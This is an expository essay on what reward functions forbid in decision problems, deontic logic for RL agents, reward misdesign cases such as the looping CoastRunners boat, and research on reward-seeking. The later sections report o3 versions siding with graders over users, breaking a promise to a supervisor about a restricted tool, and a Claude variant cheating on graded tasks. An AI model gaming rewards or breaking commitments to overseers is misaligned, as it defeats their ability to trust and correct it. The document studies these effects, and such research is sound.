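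In random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the largest regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, while the ranges of possible reward values still had 68 per cent of their original total length. Zero regret means that the policy is optimal under every reward left in the set. Because these problems could start in any state, each of the policy's actions was also permitted under every one of those rewards. In a larger problem about dividing computing resources between two servers, the method asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs.

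### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is optimal. For an observed policy π, the possible rewards are those for which V^π(s) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state and action. The zero reward satisfies all of these inequalities and makes every action optimal, so no action is excluded under every reward in the set.

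Skalse and colleagues show that every policy is optimal for some reward, for instance one that gives 0 for the actions the policy takes and −1 for all others. So there are rewards that explain even behaviour that isn't sensible, such as the trader discarding the goods every time.

The usual remedy is to normalise the reward, for example by requiring its largest entry to be 1. This removes the zero reward but leaves many others that forbid nothing, such as a constant reward of 1 in every state, including the end. We could go further and require the gaps to add up to 1. Then every reward in the set forbids something, but if π avoids two or more actions, no action is excluded under every reward. We can choose the gaps freely, as the section on shaping showed, so for each action that π avoids, some reward gives that action a gap of zero and divides the total among the others.

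To exclude an action, we therefore need to know more than that the behaviour was optimal. Knowing most of the reward in advance helps, but it isn't always enough. Suppose we know everything except d, which lies between 1.5 and 3, and we see the trader travel and sell dear. Then d must be at least 2. We could already exclude selling at the Farm and discarding before we saw this, but we still can't exclude selling cheap, because d might be exactly 2.

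We can also assume a minimum gap for every action that π avoids, but this assumes the exclusions we wanted to infer. It is more informative to assume that the trader is soft-optimal, which means that how often they make a mistake depends on how much reward it loses. If a trader with a temperature of 1 sells at the high price 73 per cent of the time and at the low price 27 per cent, the difference in reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. We can then exclude selling at the low price because we have seen how often the trader does it, although this conclusion is subject to sampling error and depends on how reliable the model of the trader's mistakes is.

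### Ensembles and confidence sets

Rewards learned from people's comparisons are also uncertain. One way to represent this uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, varying the random starting point or the sample of the data used for each model. We can treat the ensemble as a finite reward set and exclude the actions that every optimal policy avoids under every model in it.

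Agreement within a small ensemble is weak evidence. Suppose each model produced by the training procedure has a one in ten chance of permitting a certain action. Five independent models will then all forbid it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Adding models lowers this probability but does not correct errors that all the models share. If the people who made the comparisons consistently overlooked a flaw, every model will probably fail to penalize it.

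A confidence set gives a clearer guarantee: if it contains the true reward with probability 95 per cent, then with at least that probability, every optimal policy for the true reward avoids all the actions the set excludes. No correction for the number of excluded actions is needed, because the guarantee for each one depends on the same event, that the set contains the true reward.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same number to the rewards of two responses doesn't change the probability of preferring one to the other, so comparisons can limit the difference between the rewards but not either reward alone. If people prefer response A to response B in 80 of 100 independent comparisons, a standard 95 per cent interval for the probability of preferring A is 0.71 to 0.87, which puts the reward difference between about 0.9 and 1.9. With 6 out of 10, the interval is 0.31 to 0.83, so either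 response could have the higher reward. If a response was never compared with another, the data don't limit how its reward differs from the others, and any conclusion about it comes from how the model generalises.

The 95 per cent also depends on the preference model being right and being able to represent the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards each distinguish between some policies, the rewards must either rank all policies identically or rank some pair in opposite orders. A learned reward will almost never match the true one exactly, so they conclude that it is almost certainly "hackable", meaning that some change of policy raises the learned reward and lowers the true one.

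Two rewards can rank policies differently and still forbid the same actions. Suppose the learned reward has d = 3 and the true one has d = 2.5. Both forbid selling at the Farm, discarding, and selling at the low price. A trader who always travels and sells at the low price is worth 1.8 from the Farm under both rewards. A trader who discards the goods 30 per cent of the time and otherwise travels and sells at the high price is worth 1.89 under the learned reward and 1.575 under the true one, so the two rewards rank these traders in opposite orders. A reward set that is accurate enough to identify the forbidden actions may therefore be too inaccurate to compare suboptimal policies.

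### How likely an action is to be optimal

We can also weight the rewards in a set by probability. In their work on power-seeking, Turner and colleagues ask how likely an action is to be optimal when the reward is drawn from a distribution. Selling cheap is optimal with probability 1/3 if d is uniformly distributed between 1.5 and 3, and with probability 2/3 if d is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3. This probability depends on the chosen distribution, which is often mostly a guess.

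An excluded action always has probability zero of being optimal, but the converse doesn't always hold. For example, if three buyers pay θ, 1 − θ and 0.5, selling to the third isn't excluded, because it ties for best when θ is exactly 0.5. But θ has probability zero of being exactly 0.5 under any continuous distribution.

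## Stating the forbidden actions as obligations and prohibitions

If a robot has four actions in each of 100 grid cells, a reward can forbid up to 300 state-action pairs. Someone who reads that "left" is forbidden in cell 47 learns little about how the robot will behave. A statement such as "the robot ought to reach the charger without entering the bedroom" is easier to judge. Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition, can express such statements, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas designed a version whose statements a program can check against an MDP.

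### Obligations from optimal actions

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain why engineers can't simply state obligations in temporal logic, their usual language for specifying what must always or eventually happen. If "the car must stop" meant that the car necessarily stops, it would follow that the car does stop, and no car could ever break the rule. They also distinguish between what a car will do, what it can do, what it sees to and what it ought to do. For example, a car that slides into the next lane on a slippery road changes lanes without seeing to it.

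Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 logic, expected act utilitarianism, adapts one that John Horty published in 2001. In Horty's logic, one action is better than another only if it is preferable whatever other agents do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare the actions' expected values instead, and show that the best actions are then the optimal actions of the MDP. Despite its name, the logic doesn't assume utilitarian ethics.

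A history is one complete course of events, including everything the agent does later. An action guarantees a statement A if A is true in every history that is still possible after the action. The definitions are then:

The agent ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A.

A is prohibited if the agent ought to ensure that A is false.

A is permitted if it isn't prohibited, so at least one optimal action leaves A possible.

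If A is the statement "the agent now takes action a", then A is prohibited exactly when a has a positive gap. The forbidden actions are therefore the simplest prohibitions in this logic. At the Farm, the trader ought to travel and is prohibited from selling or discarding the goods.

Ties between optimal actions weaken obligations. If selling at the Farm earned 2.7, the trader would only be obliged to travel or sell, and could choose either. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) gives an example in which two optimal actions share no labelled outcome, so the agent has no obligations there.

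### A small tree

The 2022 paper illustrates the definitions with a tree in which an agent first chooses between K1 and K2. K2 ends the decision, while K1 leads to a second choice between K3 and K4. The letters A, B, H and T label what is true in each history.

| Choices | Probability | True in this history | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 0.5 | B, H | 10 |
| K2 | 0.5 | B, T | 5 |
| K1, then K3 | 1 | A | 7 |
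| K1, then K4 | 0.7 | B, H | 8 |
| K1, then K4 | 0.3 | B, T | 4 |

K2 is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. K3 is worth 7 and K4 is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, so K1 is worth 7. K2 is the only optimal first action, and K1 has a gap of 0.5.

B is true in both histories that K2 leaves possible, so the agent ought to ensure B. It has no obligation to ensure H, which depends on chance, but it ought to ensure that H has a probability of at least 0.5. A is prohibited because K2 rules it out.

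If the agent takes K1 anyway, K3 is then optimal, so the agent ought to ensure A, which was prohibited one step earlier.

Deontic logicians call an obligation that applies after a violation "contrary to duty". Shea-Blymyer discusses a standard example, in which a cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Horty's logic handles this with conditional obligations, which compare only the histories in which the condition is true. With values of 9 for no fence, 8 for a white fence and 7 for any other fence, both rules hold. Similarly, a trader who doesn't travel ought to sell at the Farm instead of discarding the goods. The 2022 logic doesn't yet include conditional obligations.

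### Checking an obligation

The statements inside an obligation come from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express claims such as "with probability at least 0.6, the agent eventually reaches the goal". To check whether an agent ought to ensure A from a given state, the 2022 algorithm works as follows:

1. Run value iteration and collect all the optimal actions in that state.
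2. For each of them, build a copy of the MDP in which it is the only available first action.
3. Use the model checker PRISM to test whether A holds in the copy.
4. Report an obligation if A holds in every copy, and no obligation if it fails in any.

After the first action, the copy still allows every choice, so a lower bound on a probability has to hold for all later behaviour, including bad behaviour.

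This procedure tests an obligation that someone has already written down. Listing all of an agent's obligations is impractical, because there can be more than 100,000 short formulas alone. Many obligations are also trivial, since the logic makes anything that is bound to be true obligatory. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) lists "no vacuous obligations" among the principles that philosophers have proposed for avoiding this. One way to enforce this principle is to discard any obligation that holds under every available first action. Similarly, Horty's logic has an operator under which an agent sees to something only if it might otherwise have been false.

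### The pilot study

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead built a tool that learns which obligations a designer finds interesting. The tool proposes an obligation that the model checker has confirmed, the designer scores the obligation from 0 to 100, and a statistical model uses the scores to choose the next proposal.

Four graduate students in computer science tried the tool on a small grid with a goal and a cliff. Each move went in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time and otherwise in one of the other three. Each student scored 10 random obligations and then 20 proposals, one at a time. Finally, they scored a mixture of 10 obligations generated by the trained tool and 10 new random ones.

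The tool's obligations took 19 of the 20 places (95 per cent) in the top-rated quarter across the four students. Their mean score was 66, against 13 for the random ones. The random obligations were easy to beat because most were trivially true. One limited the probability of staying in a certain cell until the agent fell off the cliff, but that cell was a wall the agent could never enter.

The statistical model was also much better at separating the two groups than at ranking the tool's own proposals. Its predictions correlated with the students' scores at 0.77 over all the obligations, but at only 0.16 among those the tool had generated. The proposals tended to become repetitive, and the example had no ethical content.

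One generated obligation was to reach cell 15 with probability at least 0.6. This cell is next to the start, on the side away from the cliff. The best first move enters it 70 per cent of the time, so the obligation holds whatever the agent does next. From this obligation, the designer can see which way the agent will set out.

Another obligation, about reaching the goal, requires less, though it seems more important. Its formal statement is that not every later policy has a probability of at most 0.6 of reaching the goal, so only some later policy has to exceed 0.6. The paper notes that the agent can meet this obligation whatever its first action is.

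### Obligations for whole policies

The goal example shows the limits of obligations that depend only on the first action. An agent can make a good first move and then head for the cliff, so its first move can't guarantee that it will probably reach the goal. Similarly, the trader at the Farm isn't obliged to ensure that the crate sells for 3, because a cheap sale is still possible after travelling. The logic even permits the cheap sale when judged from the Farm, although the reward forbids it at the Market.

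Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore define an agent as having a strategic obligation to ensure A if A holds under every optimal policy. Once a policy fixes the agent's choices, only chance remains, so each PCTL statement is either true or false. The trader's only optimal policy is to travel and sell at the high price, so at the Farm he now has a strategic obligation to ensure that the crate sells for 3.

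The paper gives one algorithm for checking these obligations and another for modifying an existing policy to meet them. Its examples are small grid worlds and MDPs that approximate the decisions of neural networks.

### Checking one optimal policy is not enough

The definition covers every optimal policy, but the 2024 checker breaks ties and examines only one, so it can report an obligation that another optimal policy violates.

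Suppose the trader is at the Market, where the only two actions are selling to a licensed dealer and selling to a smuggler. Both pay 3, and both have a gap of zero. If the checker picks the dealer, it finds that the goods reach a licensed buyer with probability 1, and reports that the trader ought to ensure this. But selling to the smuggler is also optimal, so there is no such obligation. If the checker broke the tie the other way, it would report an obligation to sell to the smuggler. A designer who trusted the first report could deploy a system that sells to smugglers while maximising its reward.

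We can fix this by checking all the permitted actions together. We delete only the forbidden actions from the MDP. Every remaining policy is optimal, however it combines the permitted actions. A model checker can then compute the lowest probability of an event over all these policies. The agent ought to ensure that the event has probability at least λ if and only if this minimum is at least λ. For an upper limit on the probability, we use the maximum instead. In the example, the lowest probability of a licensed sale is 0, so this method no longer produces the false obligation.

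This also fixes the problem with the 2022 algorithm, which handles ties in the first action but then lets the agent take any action. In the reduced MDP, the agent can choose any optimal action, but no others.

The repair works even when we can't tell whether two actions tie. If we delete only the actions that a test has proved forbidden, the reduced MDP still contains every optimal policy. Any probability limit that holds for all the remaining policies is therefore a real obligation, though we may miss others.

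Statements that combine several limits can't always be checked one limit at a time. Suppose A is "the dealer gets the goods with probability at least 0.5, or the smuggler does". Every policy satisfies A, even one that chooses between the buyers by coin flip. But a program that tests each half separately over all the policies misses the obligation, because neither half holds for every policy.

### Obligations that someone imposes

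So far, the obligations have come from the reward that the agent maximises. Makarova and Abbas consider a home-care robot that has to respect a household's norms. They start instead from an obligation that the designer has written, and look for the policy that earns the most mission reward while meeting it.

The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the obligation. In each state, it considers only the actions that keep the required event probable enough, and switches to the best of these if that raises the policy's value. It stops when no single change helps, but a better policy may still exist, because whether one risky action is acceptable depends on the risks taken elsewhere. In a four-state example, the algorithm found the best policy, with a value of 71.05. In a six-state grid, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy had a value of 78.71. Adding random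 changes helped, but for a harder obligation on the same grid, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the best setting.

### Is it really an obligation?

In this logic, an agent ought to do whatever maximises the reward, so a higher price at the Farm can turn the trader's obligation to travel into a prohibition. A reader might naturally object that this "ought" only describes what maximisation requires and isn't an obligation.

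The 2021 paper treats obligations as distinct from a system's mission, but also calls Horty's logic "the deontic logic of utility maximization". Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keeps obligations separate from utility maximization. Neufeld criticises many attempts to build "ethical" agents with reinforcement learning for ignoring the complexities of reasoning about norms, and proposes a separate supervisor that removes any action violating a given set of norms. If every action violates a norm, the supervisor picks the least bad action.

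Moral dilemmas support the objection. People sometimes feel bound by two duties that they can't both fulfil. In expected act utilitarianism, obligations never conflict. If two incompatible actions tie for best, the agent may take either without violating any obligation.

A possible defence is that the numbers can measure moral value. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) builds on a proposal by Daniel Lassiter, who argues that the scale behind "ought" has the same mathematical form as expected utility but measures moral value instead of personal benefit. One example is a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. If the shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five on average, so the rescuers ought to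 block neither. This sounds like a genuine obligation because the numbers represent lives saved. If they represented the mine owner's profits, the calculation would be the same, but few people would call the result a duty. Whether an "ought" is moral can't be determined from the mathematics, because it depends on what the reward measures and why anyone should care about it.

Makarova and Abbas answer the objection by separating two rewards: an explicit mission reward and an implicit "deontic" reward that corresponds to the obligation. Meeting the obligation means acting optimally under the deontic reward. The agent then maximises its mission reward among the policies that do so.

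They concede that this may be circular. They suspect that some requirements in PCTL, like some in a related temporal logic, can't be expressed as a reward for each step. If so, the deontic reward would have to score whole histories. But deciding which histories deserve the highest score requires a logical statement of what is best, which is what the score was supposed to explain.

A small example supports their suspicion. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, each between a safe action and one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the obligation is to avoid disaster with probability at least 0.85. Taking one risk is acceptable because the probability of avoiding disaster is still 0.9, but taking both lowers it to 0.81. A deontic reward that made every acceptable policy optimal would have to permit each risky action. Any combination of permitted actions is optimal, so taking both risks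 would be optimal too. Therefore no reward on these states and actions can make exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Such a reward is possible if the state also records whether the agent has already taken a risk, but other requirements may need far more memory.

Makarova and Abbas reply that scoring whole histories is a practical difficulty and not, on the face of it, a philosophical one. They add that deriving obligations from a reward is natural but not essential, and cite a deontic logic by van Berkel and Lyon that uses no utilities. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm works directly with the designer's formula, so it never computes the deontic reward.

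That reply defends the algorithm better than it defends the idea that obligations come from utilities. If people choose the formula first, its authority comes from them, and the deontic reward explains nothing further. The obligations derived from a mission reward are still useful as descriptions of that reward, but a designer who learns that the trader "ought" to sell to a smuggler has no reason to conclude that the sale is right.

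## Checking a reward by what it forbids, and what this says about trained systems

A reward that permits a sale to a smuggler needs changing, and it takes less work to find this out before training a system on it. To check a reward, the designer first lists, without looking at the reward, the actions that the system must take, may take or must not take in particular states. The designer then computes the gap for each action and compares the results with the list. The reward is wrong if an action the system must take has a positive gap, or if one it must not take has a gap of zero. If that second action is the only one in its state with a gap of zero, the reward requires it.

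It is usually harmless for a reward to forbid an action that the designer allows but doesn't require. For example, if the designer doesn't mind whether the trader travels or sells at the Farm, the reward can forbid selling there. The reward would permit both only if the two actions were exactly tied, and a small change could break the tie.

The gaps also show how large a repair has to be. Raising an action's reward by more than its gap makes it the only permitted action in its state. To forbid a permitted action, it is enough to lower its reward by more than the state's value would fall if we deleted the action. For selling dear at the Market, that fall is 1. But a repair in one state can change which actions are forbidden in another, so we have to recompute the whole set after each change. For example, if the Farm gave a reward of 1.9, a penalty of 1.5 on selling dear would lower the value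 of travelling from 2.7 to 1.8, and the reward would then forbid travelling too.

### A boat that never finishes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reward that would have failed this check. People understand the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim and trained an agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

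The agent's strategy also scored higher than anyone could by completing the course normally, so no policy that maximizes the score completes it normally. This applies MacQueen's test to whole plans, using the strategy's score as a lower bound on the best possible score. We don't need to know the best possible score, and the circling doesn't have to be optimal. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based and so changed the optimal policy.

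The obvious repair is to add a bonus for finishing, but it has to be large enough. In a simplified version, suppose circling earns 0.3 points per step forever, which is worth 30 at γ = 0.99. The finish line is 60 steps from the lagoon, with no targets in between, and crossing it ends the race. At the line, turning back to circle is worth 0.99⁶⁰ × 30, or about 16.4, so a bonus of 20 makes crossing the only permitted action. But in the lagoon, that bonus is worth only 10.9, compared with 30 for circling, so the reward still forbids leaving. The bonus has to exceed about 55 before a boat in the lagoon should head for the line.

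With the bonus of 20, the gap for leaving the lagoon is only about 0.6, because a boat that leaves can be back two steps later. Leaving for good loses 19, so a designer who ignored small gaps would miss the fault.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards that researchers had used to train driving agents. They reviewed 19 publications, including every one they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and picked 10 arbitrarily for close study. Only one described its problem thoroughly, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They could do the calculation for nine of the rewards.

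The comparison covered three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway there, and one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards ranked the crash above staying parked, although anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash.

The other two needed a finer test. Write G for the total reward of a drive, and let p be the probability of success at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

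p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash) = G(parked)

For example, if a successful drive of 10 km earns 100, a crash −900 and staying parked 0, then p is 0.9, or nine successful drives for every crash. The car covers 90 km on the successful drives and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash halfway, so driving and staying parked have the same expected reward at one crash per 95 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes more often should stay parked.

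Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates for American drivers. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. The teenagers' crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the ordinary rate for their age group by 37, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Neither point makes much difference for the other eight rewards, because the gap is so large.

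These comparisons concern whole drives, so a reward that fails the test forbids staying parked for good but may still allow waiting one more second. They also leave out discounting, which Knox and colleagues treat as part of the learning method rather than the task. Nearly all the papers discounted in training, and this can change the result. If a drive earns 1 for each of 100 steps of progress and then −200 for a crash, its undiscounted total is −100, so staying parked is better. At γ = 0.9, the penalty shrinks to about 0.005 and the drive is worth almost 10. The check should therefore use the training program's discount factor, and ideally the undiscounted total as well.

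A heavy crash penalty can teach an untrained policy never to move, which is one defence of lenient rewards. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true size as the driving improves.

Knox and colleagues also asked the teams how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until their agent drove satisfactorily. A reward designed this way can have a serious fault and still produce acceptable behaviour with the learning algorithm and amount of training used while adjusting it. The researchers suspect that designers then train for longer with the final reward, which gives the agent more time to learn to exploit the fault.

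### The same reward in a different world

The trader's reward forbids travelling instead of selling at the Farm once the chance of reaching the Market drops to 0.3. In the driving example above, the reward permits setting out at an 8 per cent risk of a crash but forbids it when ice raises the risk to 12 per cent. A designer who ran the check with the wrong probability would get the wrong prohibition, even if the arithmetic was correct.

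We can bound how much error in the model a prohibition survives. Let η be the largest error in the probability that an action leads to any given group of states, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest optimal values. The error then has the same effect as changing each reward by at most γηR, so no gap changes by more than

2γηR/(1 − γ).

For the trader this is 54η, so the gap of 1.7 is guaranteed to stay positive only if η is below about 0.03. But the probability of arriving can fall from 1 to 0.37 before selling at the Farm becomes permitted. If the designer knows which probabilities are doubtful, recomputing the gaps over the values they could take is much more useful than the general bound.

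A model can also omit something. If the designer of the boat race had assumed that each target disappears for good once the boat hits it, circling would have earned nothing in the model after the first lap. The reward would have passed the check, and the agent would still have learned to circle in the lagoon.

### Systems too large for a table

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 1,000 tokens. Nobody can list the gaps of all these responses, so a designer has to sample some and estimate their values.

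It is easier to show by sampling that a reward is faulty than that it is sound. Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 1 for passing its tests, and no response can get more. A single response that cheats and is certain to get 1 proves that the reward permits cheating. To prove that an action is forbidden, we need an upper bound on the total reward that could follow it. This is easy to find when the response ends the task and we can see its score, but hard when the agent has hundreds of steps left. Trying an action and then following the current policy gives only a lower bound on the action's optimal value, because a better policy might get more reward after the same action.

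Knox and colleagues suggest testing a suspicious behaviour by taking a recorded run that contains it, changing the run as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the total reward of the two versions. If the original has the higher total, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. This test only works for behaviour that somebody has already seen. A cheat that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, but it will occur about 100 times in a million training attempts, and training can reinforce it each time.

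### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Even a complete and correct forbidden set describes only optimal policies, and training may not reach one. Denis's agent ended up taking the small reward in all five runs, after billions of samples. A penalty for moving away from a reference model also changes which policies are optimal. If we know that a policy is close to optimal, the sum of gaps still limits how often it takes a forbidden action, but we rarely know this for a large system.

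A more basic objection to inferring a system's behaviour from its reward is that the simplest training methods don't require the system to represent or pursue the reward. The program samples an action, then adjusts the system to make that action more likely if it earned a high reward. The reward determines the size of the adjustment. Alex Turner made this argument in 2022, and Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats one of Turner's examples, in which a system might have learned only to grab trash when it detects some near the centre of its view. In Redwood Research's "behavioral selection model", such patterns gain influence to the extent that they lead to behaviour that gets them selected, and patterns that were more likely to begin with have an advantage.

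A learned behaviour can match the reward throughout training and conflict with it later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. In those levels, running right and seeking the coin are the same behaviour, so the reward can't favour one over the other. When the coin is moved to the left, the reward forbids running away from it, but the agent still runs right.

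*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to study how training spreads traits that nobody rewarded. The main idea is that if an update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor w, and w averages 1, then the average level of any trait changes by the covariance of w with the trait. Suppose a model's responses are 40 per cent correct and polite, 10 per cent correct and blunt, 10 per cent wrong and polite, and 40 per cent wrong and blunt. An update that multiplies correct responses by 1.2 and wrong ones by 0.8 raises politeness from 50 to 56 per cent. If training continues until every response is correct, 80 per cent are polite, even though the reward is only for correctness and permits blunt correct answers just as much as polite ones.

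The paper tests this on a small table of prompts and responses, trained with GRPO, a method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Every run used the same reward function, but the runs differed in how common the trait was at first and how strongly it was associated with good responses. The equation tracked the trait very closely, and a trait that no response displayed could not spread or decline. The forbidden set would be identical in all these runs, so it couldn't be used to predict which permitted responses the trained policy would favour.

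### Evidence that models learn to please the grader

On this account, caring about reward is one pattern that training might select. Højmark and colleagues looked for it in OpenAI's o3. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the process that scores its outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a model that aims to score well and one that aims to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

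So they trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy writes more code in the first style than the second copy does, the model is following the grader's preference. Training on the grader's preference alone would have given an ambiguous result, since a model might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt would also have been unreliable, because models can recognise such a prompt as a test.

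They applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and a fictional EU law, the differences changed comparatively little.

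In a second experiment, about honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports the same pattern in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

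To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. A model trained to cheat on tests shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, because the experiment changed the belief and measured what followed. It is more limited evidence about AI systems in general, because the tests were mostly about coding and the o3 versions hadn't had the safety training that a released model gets. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn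 the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures, and they verified it across several training methods and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, where reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the environments are varied enough. For example, if 1,000 updates are spread over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced about 10 times, while working out what the grader rewards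 can be reinforced in all 1,000 updates.

I don't think this contradicts Turner's argument. Reward can act purely as a selection pressure and still select a system that pursues reward. It may also select a system with a similar motivation, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several such motivations are at least about as plausible.

### What a derived prohibition predicts

If training has only instilled habits, a forbidden action should become rare in situations like those in training, provided the system tried the action there and got less reward for it. The prohibition predicts very little about what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation. For example, a trader might learn to sell to the left because the better-paying buyer was always there. If the buyers swap places, the trader will sell to the lower-paying one, which the reward forbids with a gap of 1.

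If the system seeks reward, prohibitions can carry over to new situations, but they depend on the reward function the system believes is in use. A reward-seeking trader would adapt if the buyers swapped places. But if it believed that the grader now gives a reward of 4 for a cheap sale, it would sell cheap on purpose. To predict its behavior, we would have to recompute the forbidden set with 4 in place of 2. If it expects no grading, we have no reward to compute with.

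The same model can have both dispositions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It misbehaved on those tests too when a grader was in plain view and the prompt included a statement that it would be graded.

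If the reward requires an unwanted action, that is a bad sign, because training will tend to reinforce the action as a habit and a reward-seeker will look for it. If the reward forbids the action, that is weaker reassurance, and what would strengthen it depends on what the system has learned. Training with the buyers in varied positions would correct the trader who sells to the left. It would not change the reward-seeking trader, who already sells at the higher price wherever the buyers are, as long as it believes that doing so earns more reward.
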